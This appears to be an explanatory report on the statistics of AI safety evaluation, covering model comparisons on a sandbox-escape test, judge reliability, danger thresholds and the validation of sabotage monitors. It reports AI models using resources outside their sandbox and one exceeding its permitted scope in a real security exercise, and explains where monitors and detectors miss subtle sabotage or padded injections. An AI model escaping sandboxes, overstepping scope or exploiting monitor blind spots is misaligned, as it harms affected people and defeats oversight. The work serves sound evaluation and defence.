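A guardrail can also report degrees of severity. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets a children's service block what a research tool would allow. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, so an operator can be strict about chemical weapons and more lenient about regulated professional advice. It also suggests sending uncertain prompts to a larger model, and those that remain uncertain to a person.

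Referring close cases to human reviewers is expensive if there are many of them. At ten minutes a case, referring 5% of 100,000 daily prompts would take about 104 reviewers. Chatbot users won't wait for a reviewer, so human review is more practical for an agent's high-stakes actions or for decisions about suspending accounts. Reviewers would also mostly see cases on which annotators disagree, so the company would need a way to decide what its policy means and apply that decision to later cases.

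## Why can a test that separates very different systems not separate similar ones?

Even with a perfect judge, testers may be unable to tell which of two models is safer. Each model misbehaves in some scenarios and behaves well in others, so its score depends partly on which scenarios the testers happened to choose. If two models are close, the less safe one can score better by chance.

Anthropic's results from November 2026 easily separate Claude Mythos 5.2 from the older Mythos 5 but cannot separate it from Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave its Claude models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus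 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates at which two models misbehave. The number of scenarios that each model needs is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Testers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and they want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that does. On a bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.

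For 3.3% and 39%, the formula gives 17 scenarios per model. The approximation is rough for such small counts, and an exact test would need a few more, but fewer than 25. For 3.1% and 3.3%, the formula gives about 121,600. It divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of scenarios.

The figures probably come from Siren, a test that leaves something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish its task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe the test in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, and Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* that it has more than 1,700 scenarios. If each model faced 1,700 of them once, Mythos 5.2 used outside resources in about 53 and Opus 5.5 in about 56. If the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a new set of 1,700 scenarios would reverse the models'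 order about a third of the time.

Siren also counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox at all, and how often it uses what it finds there without a reasonable claim to permission. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, gives rates for both. The number of scenarios needed depends heavily on which measure and which models the testers compare:

| Comparison | Rates | Scenarios needed per model |
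|---|---|---|
| Use of outside resources, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 | 3.3% and 39% | 17 |
| Unauthorised use, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 12.7% and 25.8% | 140 |
| Reaching outside, lowest and highest recent models | 21% and 32% | 250 |
| Unauthorised use, lowest and highest recent models | 0.6% and 1.6% | 1,700 |
| Use of outside resources, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 3.1% and 3.3% | 121,600 |

Siren is just about large enough for the fourth comparison. But that comparison is between the lowest and highest of several scores, which is the gap that luck is most likely to have widened, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than it appears in the table.

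Giving both models the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed, because only those in which the models behave differently count towards the comparison. If both models misbehaved in the same 2.2% of scenarios, the number in the last row would fall to about 39,000. Running each of the 1,700 scenarios 72 times would also produce enough runs, but the conclusion would apply mainly to those 1,700 scenarios. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, so they reveal little about how the models would behave in other scenarios.

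Few people need to know which of these two models is better by 0.2 points. With 1,700 scenarios each, Mythos 5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points lower than Opus 5.5's to 1.0 point higher, which is enough to conclude that neither is much worse than the other on this test. With only 17 scenarios each, each model would probably have misbehaved once or not at all, which would not have been evidence that they were equally safe.

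### What zero failures prove

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent scenarios without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate can be taken as the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, that rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 100 scenarios are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

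杨's article reports that with three mitigations in place, including a clear description of the sandbox's rules, the rate of unauthorised use was 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Zero failures in 1,700 scenarios rules out rates above about 0.18%, and 0.1% is about two failures. If Mythos 5 and another model had the same true rate and failed twice between them, one model would have both failures half the time, so this result is no reason to think that Mythos 5 is still the riskiest of the six. The mitigations clearly work for Mythos 5 in this test, since its rate was 25.8% without them.

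Tests that use real computer systems are often much smaller. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. If a newer model had no such runs in 43, its true rate could still be as high as 7%, but that would be a clear improvement. Testers would need about 186 runs of each model, however, to show that the newer model's rate was half as high.

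The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If a search catches only a share t of them, the limit rises to 3/(nt). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where a model had broken into a real system during a test. This search found three, but it had left out some transcripts from models with internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

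Dividing three by 481 million would be a mistake here because most of those models probably had no way to reach a real system. The scan's miss rate is also uncertain. The scan found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with missing as many as 53% of incidents, and known incidents are probably easier to find than new ones.

### Judges that choose between two answers

When a judge picks the better of two answers, the usual way to turn its verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, and the chance that a system with strength a beats one with strength b is:

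chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When two systems are close, even a sound judge's verdicts look nearly random. Equal systems each win half the time, and a log-odds gap of 0.24 gives the stronger one only 56% of wins. A gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Most studies of these judges concern the general quality of answers rather than their safety, but the same statistics apply. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many human judgments are needed to show that one chatbot is better than another. If the better one wins a share ½ + δ of comparisons, 90% power requires about 2.63/δ² judgments. That is 16 judgments for a 90% win rate, 731 for 56% and more than 26,000 for 51%.

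Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts, the median margin takes only 26 judgments to detect. But 17.6% of pairs had margins of 10 points or less, which take at least 263. In a similar collection for code, the share was 41%. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because Lee discarded ties and because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more judgments.

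Choosing how many judgments to spend on each kind of prompt does little to settle a close comparison if the difference between the models is spread thinly over all kinds. Lee proves that no scheme then does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. A small pilot followed by concentrated testing helps only when the difference lies in a few kinds of prompt. That could well be true of safety, where two models may behave alike on most topics and differ only on a few, such as requests about malware.

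Lee also argues that curated tests such as MT-Bench make differences easier to detect by reducing the variation between prompts. The evidence is mixed, since the margins Lee reports for MT-Bench are slightly smaller than Chatbot Arena's at the tenth percentile, the lower quartile and the median.

### When close answers get the same score

A judge that scores answers separately may give close ones the same score. A system could use a judge's scores to choose the best of several answers to show a user, which is known as best-of-n selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% in the reference labels.

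The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. Most of that agreement came from distinguishing prompts with generally good answers from prompts with generally bad ones. Among answers to the same prompt, where the choice has to be made, the correlation was 0.27. Choosing answers by score achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

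Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped a lot. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. More convincingly, when the judge's separate scores were tied but the reference labels were not, its direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its scores didn't show.

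One statistical reason is that comparing two separate scores combines the noise of both, which makes it about 1.4 times as large as the noise in one. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a direct comparison is more accurate if its noise is below that level. Direct comparison is still less accurate on close pairs. In Landesberg's data, accuracy was 94.1% when the reference labels were far apart and 66.3% when they were close.

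The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, older OpenAI models to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. Both answers were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. This rate varied widely between tasks. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on a few tasks the verdicts were close to a coin flip.

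Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so some of these flips may come from that order rather than from pure chance. One of the judges showed a significant preference for whichever answer came first.

A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. The closest pairs need many more. If a judge picks one answer 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will still go to the other about a quarter of the time. Repeating the vote also shows only which answer the judge tends to pick, and that answer may be wrong. The two judges' majorities agreed on 76% of tasks, and rewording the instructions changed the majority in 25% of the cases tested.

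### Do flips on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that critics of AI judges worry about the wrong errors. People usually assess a judge by whether its verdict stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped, whether its preferences are consistent (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C), and how often it agrees with people on individual pairs. All three count every pair equally, so close pairs, where most disagreements occur, largely determine the results.

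Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a good judge should often favor the weaker of two closely matched systems. If their strengths differ by 0.24, the expected verdict is only 1.27 times as likely as the opposite one. Flipped verdicts in both directions are then ordinary noise and average out over many comparisons. If the strengths differ by 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely, so a judge that often gives the opposite one must be making real errors, which distort the ranking. People also disagree with one another most on close pairs, so a judge's disagreement with them there is weak evidence about the judge's quality.

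Brocai and Becker support this with a simulation in which every judge agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time. The judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong, and those whose errors were mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

They then tested six small models on two collections of human-rated texts, school reading passages and student essays. A model's consistency on distant pairs predicted the quality of its ranking very well, with a correlation of 0.90. For consistency on close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. When the order of the reading passages in each pair was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings were about equally good, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking.

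The correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and collection, and from educational texts rather than chatbot answers, but the theory is sound and the results fit it. The argument largely resolves the concern about flip rates for anyone ranking many systems of varied quality. On a leaderboard with 20 models, most pairs differ widely in quality, each model takes part in hundreds of comparisons, and presenting every pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first answer, so a high flip rate is a poor reason to reject a judge in that setting.

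The argument is much weaker when the systems to be ranked are all close, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge for leaderboards of leading models. Averaging over many comparisons removes noise but not a consistent bias. They describe a judge that is accurate when a pair is far apart but relies on something irrelevant, such as which answer is longer, when a pair is close. They rightly say that this judge would rank varied systems well. Suppose it compares two models that are about equally safe on 90% of prompts. Model A writes the longer answer on 70% of those. On the remaining prompts, Model B is clearly safer 80% of the time and Model A 20%. Model A would win 65% of comparisons despite being less safe, and adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

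Averaging also doesn't help with one decision about one close pair. Errors on close pairs are common, but they do little harm when a system only shows a user the slightly worse of two similar answers. They do much more harm when a small difference leads to very different consequences, for example when it determines whether an action goes ahead or whether a company releases a model.

### Decisions near a danger threshold

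AI companies' safety policies often set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of dangerous task, and the test has 100 tasks. If a model completes 2, its true rate is plausibly between 0.6% and 7%, so the testers can conclude that it is below the threshold. If it completes 17, the plausible range is 11% to 26%, so they can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. If its true rate were 17%, they would need about 1,340 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that it is below the threshold.

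In May 2025, Anthropic's safety evaluations could settle the clear cases but not a close one. The company's policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In the same announcement, it ruled out the need for ASL-3 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and the need for the next level up, ASL-4, for Opus 4.

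More tasks wouldn't have fully solved this, because the threshold concerned what people could do in the real world with the model's help. Tests of knowledge or laboratory planning measure that only indirectly, and adding questions doesn't remove the doubt about how well they measure it.

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against people's intentions, have also come close to a boundary. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Another Anthropic assessment called it very low but higher than before. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised its rating for high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to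 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company wrote that it had changed the rating mainly because it was more uncertain, and that its evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had measured a definite increase in risk. A few incidents can move a rating that is already near a boundary, even if they might not have moved one in the middle of its range.

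Outside reviewers can disagree about such ratings without disputing the test results. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, the evaluation organisation that released MALT, reviewed this claim in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and didn't think the report adequately supported it. By August, according to a report on Webull, Anthropic still considered its models below its threshold for automated research but was less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't distinguish one just below the threshold from one far above it.

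METR was more confident comparing Mythos 5.2 with another model than judging whether it had reached a threshold. In its November 2026 evaluation summary, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

Another way to assess a new model is to compare it with one already judged safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable for a single step, but a long chain of such comparisons could hide a gradual change. Suppose each of five successive models raised the misbehaviour rate by one percentage point, taking it from 3% to 8%. A test with 1,700 scenarios would probably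 miss any given increase, but about 320 scenarios would be enough to tell 3% from 8%. Testers should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed earlier one.

### Safety margins and their cost

A safety margin means applying safeguards before a model is known to have crossed the threshold. One simple rule is to clear a model only if the whole plausible range for its true rate is below the threshold. In the example with 100 tasks and a threshold of 20%, this rule would clear models that completed 12 or fewer. A model whose true rate was exactly 20% would have about a 2.5% chance of being cleared.

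This rule often fails models that are safe but close to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail about three times in four, so the company would usually restrict it unnecessarily. With 1,000 tasks, the limit would be 175, or 17.5%, and the same model would pass about 99% of the time. More testing therefore allows a narrower margin, as long as the tasks measure the danger well. If they don't, the margin also has to allow for that error, which the formula doesn't include.

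Legitimate users bear much of this burden. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as penetration testing. An older model answers these requests instead, and organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If that is right, most of the earlier blocks were avoidable, and better classifiers removed them without reducing the safety margin.

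A precaution also works only where it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The commentary on the Risk Report traces the gap to a setting meant for internal testing, which also switched off the classifier's logs, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later scanned the conversations and had people check 62 that the scan had flagged as high-risk. It found no misuse in which a model had given an attacker practical help.

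## How can an evaluation be validated so that it holds for close cases?

To get results that hold for close cases, an evaluator should grade the test cases by difficulty, include hard negatives, and set the threshold on realistic traffic. The evaluator should then report the true-positive rate for each grade at a fixed false-positive rate, calculate precision over a range of base rates, and repeat the checks after deployment. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company follows these steps for a monitor meant to detect sabotage in its coding agents' sessions.

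### Building the test set

The company collects 1,000 sabotaged sessions and grades 700 as blatant, 200 as partly concealed and 100 as subtle. The number of trained reviewers who spot the sabotage within ten minutes is a better basis for these grades than the monitor's own scores, which would make the monitor do badly on the hardest grade by definition.

The company takes 10,000 safe sessions from real work, including 500 hard negatives, such as an agent deleting a failing test because the user asked it to. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating this mix beside every precision figure and reporting a separate false-positive rate for each kind of safe session.

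They also recommend checking for telltale wording with a simple word-counting classifier, and altering anything an attacker controls. When they added 1,200 characters of padding to the attackers' planted text, one detector's true-positive rate fell from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the padded attacks still fooled the agent.

Evaluators should test detectors that rely on a bank of reference examples, such as MTK, with several different banks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the bank, detection of one family of jailbreaks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's developers had published a single configuration for each of four chat models. Among about 50 configurations compared per model, theirs had the highest mean AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth.

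### Setting the threshold and reporting each grade

The company wants a false-positive rate of 1%. It first sets the threshold on a curated set of harmless tasks, where the monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and catches 86% of the sabotage. But this threshold flags 3.5% of real safe sessions. The company therefore sets a new threshold on a separate sample of real sessions. Some of these might contain sabotage, but only the highest-scoring sessions affect the threshold, so people need to check only a few hundred.

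| Kind of session | Number | Flagged with curated threshold | Flagged with real-traffic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant sabotage | 700 | 690 (99%) | 658 (94%) |
| Partly concealed sabotage | 200 | 150 (75%) | 104 (52%) |
| Subtle sabotage | 100 | 20 (20%) | 7 (7%) |
| **All sabotage** | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 769 (77%) |
| Ordinary safe | 9,500 | 200 (2.1%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Hard negative | 500 | 150 (30%) | 62 (12.4%) |
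| **All safe** | 10,000 | 350 (3.5%) | 100 (1.0%) |

The monitor misses 93% of subtle sabotage when false alarms are limited to 1% of real sessions, and most of the false alarms come from the 5% of safe sessions that are hard negatives. The AUROC and the 86% alone don't show either fact. If hard negatives rose to 20% of safe sessions, the overall false-positive rate would nearly triple, to 2.8%.

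A threshold should be tested on different tasks from those used to set it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply if it resembles retrieved text too closely. Xiao chose thresholds that flagged fewer than 2% of legitimate replies to one set of request templates. On 192 replies to new templates, the guardrail flagged 15 from one model and 69 from another. It also caught only one of the 19 replies that passed an attacker's instructions on to other agents.

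### Precision over a range of base rates

The company doesn't know how common or how subtle sabotage will be, so it calculates results for several base rates and two mixes of sabotage. The first is the mix in the test set, where the monitor catches 77% of the sabotage. The second is 10% blatant, 30% partly concealed and 60% subtle. Given its catch rate for each grade, the monitor would catch 29% of the second mix.

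| Base rate | Precision, test mix | Precision, mostly subtle | Sabotaged share of unflagged, test mix | Sabotaged share of unflagged, mostly subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 44% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 19% | 42% |

When half of all sessions contain sabotage, precision barely depends on how subtle the sabotage is, but the share of unflagged sessions that contain sabotage more than doubles when most of the sabotage is subtle.

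*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, applies the same calculation to real detectors. One detector's precision falls from 89% when 10% of inputs are attacks to 7% when 0.1% are.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

A company can estimate its base rate by labelling a sample of sessions, but a random sample may contain very few unsafe ones. Suppose it has 100,000 sessions and can label 1,000. It could label 500 drawn at random from the 1,000 sessions with the highest monitor scores, and 500 from the other 99,000. Each labelled session then counts as 2 sessions in the first group and 198 in the second. If reviewers find 100 unsafe sessions in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 100 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 398, or 0.4% of all sessions. Without this weighting, the estimate would be about 10%.

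Pinterest uses a more refined version to measure how often users see content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score. The system then weights each labelled item in inverse proportion to that chance. With the same labelling budget, using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high.

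The estimate is right on average even if the risk score is poor, as long as every item has some chance of selection. In a simulation, badly degrading the score made the uncertainty range 63% wider but introduced almost no bias. This is useful for subtle cases, which often have low scores. But a single low-scoring violation can have a large effect on the estimate, as in the example, where one session accounts for half of it. Favouring high scores too strongly can also widen the uncertainty range. In one version of the simulation, a strong preference produced a sample in which a fifth of the items were violations, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with a more moderate preference.

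These estimates assume that the labels are right. Pinterest's labels come from language models, which make mistakes. If the labeller has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, and the real base rate is π, the measured rate will be:

measured rate = tπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and his co-author Gladen published in 1978:

π = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

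Suppose the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe items. If 0.1% of items are violations, the measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, because the labeller flags about as many safe items as real violations. Even if it caught every violation, the measured rate would be 0.2%. If 20% of items are violations, the false alarms hardly matter and the measured rate is 18%, slightly too low because of the misses.

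The correction works only if the company knows f very accurately. Suppose it estimates f by checking 10,000 safe items, of which the labeller flags 10. The true false-positive rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts the corrected base rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.16%. By contrast, if f were known exactly and t could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the corrected rate would range only from 0.09% to 0.11%. Dobi and colleagues give the general formula, where V is the variance of each estimate:

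V(corrected rate) ≈ [V(measured rate) + π²V(t) + (1 − π)²V(f)] / (t − f)²

When 0.1% of cases are unsafe, the uncertainty about false alarms has a weight of almost 1, and the uncertainty about misses has a weight of one millionth. At 50%, both have a weight of one quarter. A company whose unsafe cases have become common should therefore spend more of its labelling budget on finding out what the labeller misses.

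Both error rates should come from the same kind of weighted sample, because risky items may be harder to label. The correction can't account for violations that both the labeller and the experts checking it miss.

### Methods that guarantee an error rate

An observed false-positive rate of 1% doesn't guarantee 1% on new cases. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that does give a guarantee, under certain assumptions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that can interrupt a model's answer. Suppose a threshold would cause k false alarms on n safe calibration cases. The method accepts it only if:

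(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next safe case will be a false alarm. With 999 safe cases, a threshold meets a 1% limit only if it causes at most 9 false alarms. With fewer than 99 safe cases, no threshold can meet a 1% limit.

This guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 999 safe cases, about one sample in 40 would give an actual false-positive rate above 1.7%. A stricter version of the guarantee keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of samples. To be 95% sure of staying within 1%, the company could accept only 4 false alarms in 999, so it would have to raise the threshold and would get fewer detections.

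A guaranteed false-positive rate also doesn't ensure that a monitor catches any harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within the limit on two collections of harmful conversations. Their monitor caught almost all the harmful cases in one, where its classifier had trained on similar data, but less than 80% in the other.

A method called learn-then-test can limit both false alarms and missed detections. It tests candidate thresholds for a monitor and keeps those for which the calibration data show, at a chosen confidence level, that both error rates are low enough. If no threshold passes, the monitor can't meet both targets with the evidence available. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used the method to calibrate a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to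 fail. Both targets held in every run that passed.

On tasks it had not seen during calibration, the robot monitor met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of runs. Other detectors met it in 0% to 21%.

The guarantees failed on new tasks because these methods assume exchangeability, which means that if the calibration cases and the new ones were combined, every order would be equally likely. The old cases therefore can't differ systematically from the new. An attacker who adapts to the monitor breaks this assumption, and a new model or set of tools can break it too. Even when the assumption holds, a guarantee for all unsafe cases together can be met while the monitor misses almost all the subtle ones, so each grade needs its own guarantee.

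### Which changes can an evaluator correct for?

A monitor can also abstain, deciding only the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to people. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much labelled data it takes to certify that such a system's decisions are accurate enough. Suppose at least 90% of the decisions must be right and 95% actually are. An 80% chance of certifying that the system meets the requirement takes 179 labelled decisions. Certifying fifty groups at once, such as fifty tools or policy categories, takes 450 per group. If only 91% of decisions are right, just above the requirement, it takes 13,407 per group.

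They also tested what happens when conditions change after calibration. Their classifier sorted requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were outside the assistant's scope. In one test, raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% reduced precision to 75%. Reweighting the old calibration data to match the new share raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the weights instead, precision was 87% and the system decided 69% of requests.

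In another test, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't help here because the old and new requests look identical. When they made 5% of these answers wrong, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91%, with the system deciding about half of the requests. At 10%, they couldn't certify any threshold, even with new labels.

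That last result follows almost directly from the design. If a random 10% of confident correct answers become wrong and the limit on errors is 10%, even the most confident answers contain too many errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often real changes are this severe, but it does clearly separate the two kinds of change. Weights can correct for a base-rate shift because only the proportions are wrong. If cases that look the same now have different answers, the old labels are wrong, and no weighting of them can reveal the new error rate.

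If the company grades test cases by difficulty, it can correct for some of the spectrum effect by reweighting the rates for each grade, as it did to get the 29% figure. A new kind of subtle sabotage would still require new labelled cases.

### Rechecking after deployment

A change in outcomes can take a long time to detect. When 2.5% of confident answers became wrong, the drift detector that Priye and colleagues used detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

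Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a faster warning that doesn't need labels. Their system uses a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. An increase in likely errors sets off an alarm, and the operator then labels a sample and updates the system. In a simulated deployment, the researchers gradually added ten kinds of harm that the system had not trained on. It detected all ten in every run, and harmful campaigns made up a median of 11.5% of traffic at the time of detection. Updating the system within the labelling budget restored its earlier performance, up to set tolerances, in 79 of 100 episodes.

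This is a useful alarm for large changes, but 11.5% is a lot of traffic to let through before detecting one. The system can also miss changes that don't affect its error estimates, and nobody in the test was trying to evade it. The number of cases a classifier blocks is an even weaker warning sign, since it excludes the harmful cases the classifier passes.

The company should therefore also have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If 10% of sessions are sabotaged and most of the sabotage is subtle, a sample of 50 has a 98% chance of including at least one sabotaged session, though the reviewers still have to recognise it.

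### What AI companies publish about their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic use monitors to check the work of AI agents inside their own companies. These monitors work offline, reading records of the agents' actions afterwards, and people review what the monitors flag. To test the monitors, the companies write transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might cause, called synthetic attacks, and check whether the monitors flag them.

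In 2026, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed what the two companies had published and concluded that outsiders couldn't tell from it how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reported how often monitors flag synthetic attacks. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 60% of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they saw, about 43% of attacks would lead to action.

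OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts, employees notice the 10 most blatant, and the monitor flags those and 20 of the other 90. The monitor would have a perfect score on OpenAI's measure but a true-positive rate of only 30%.

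GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks realistic, because the figures mean little otherwise. Nobody knows exactly what a real attack by a misaligned model would look like, so companies should report results separately for blatant and subtle attacks.

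### Scarce cases, costly labels and disputed answers

The most serious practical objection is that few people have a large collection of subtle cases, but a small one is enough to expose a bad monitor. If a monitor catches 7 of 100 subtle cases, that puts its true catch rate between about 3% and 14%, which is clearly too low. Showing that a monitor is good takes more cases. By the calculation that Priye and colleagues use, a company would need 179 subtle cases to have an 80% chance of showing that a monitor with a true catch rate of 95% catches at least 90%, which is within reach for a large AI company. Researchers can also make subtle cases from blatant ones, for example by removing an agent's open discussion of its plan, but they then need to check that the editing hasn't left telltale signs.

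Expert labels are expensive, but language models can do much of the routine labelling. Dobi and colleagues report cutting the cost per label by about 95%. A majority vote of three models had an F1 score 1.8 points below that of a single human reviewer in one policy area and 0.6 points below in another. The labelling models may miss the same subtle cases as the monitor, so the company should reserve its experts for cases where the models' labels differ and for a random sample of cases that every model labels safe.

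Experts will disagree about the right answer in some cases. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Xiao shows that two identical transcripts can need different verdicts if the user authorised an action in only one of them. A monitor given only the transcript cannot distinguish the two cases, so evaluators should also give it the relevant permissions and policy.

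Even with that information, some disagreements will remain, but evaluators can check whether they would change the decision. Suppose experts dispute 20 of the company's 100 subtle cases, and the monitor missed all 20. Removing those cases would raise its true-positive rate on subtle sabotage from 7% to 9%, so the company could reject the monitor without settling the dispute.
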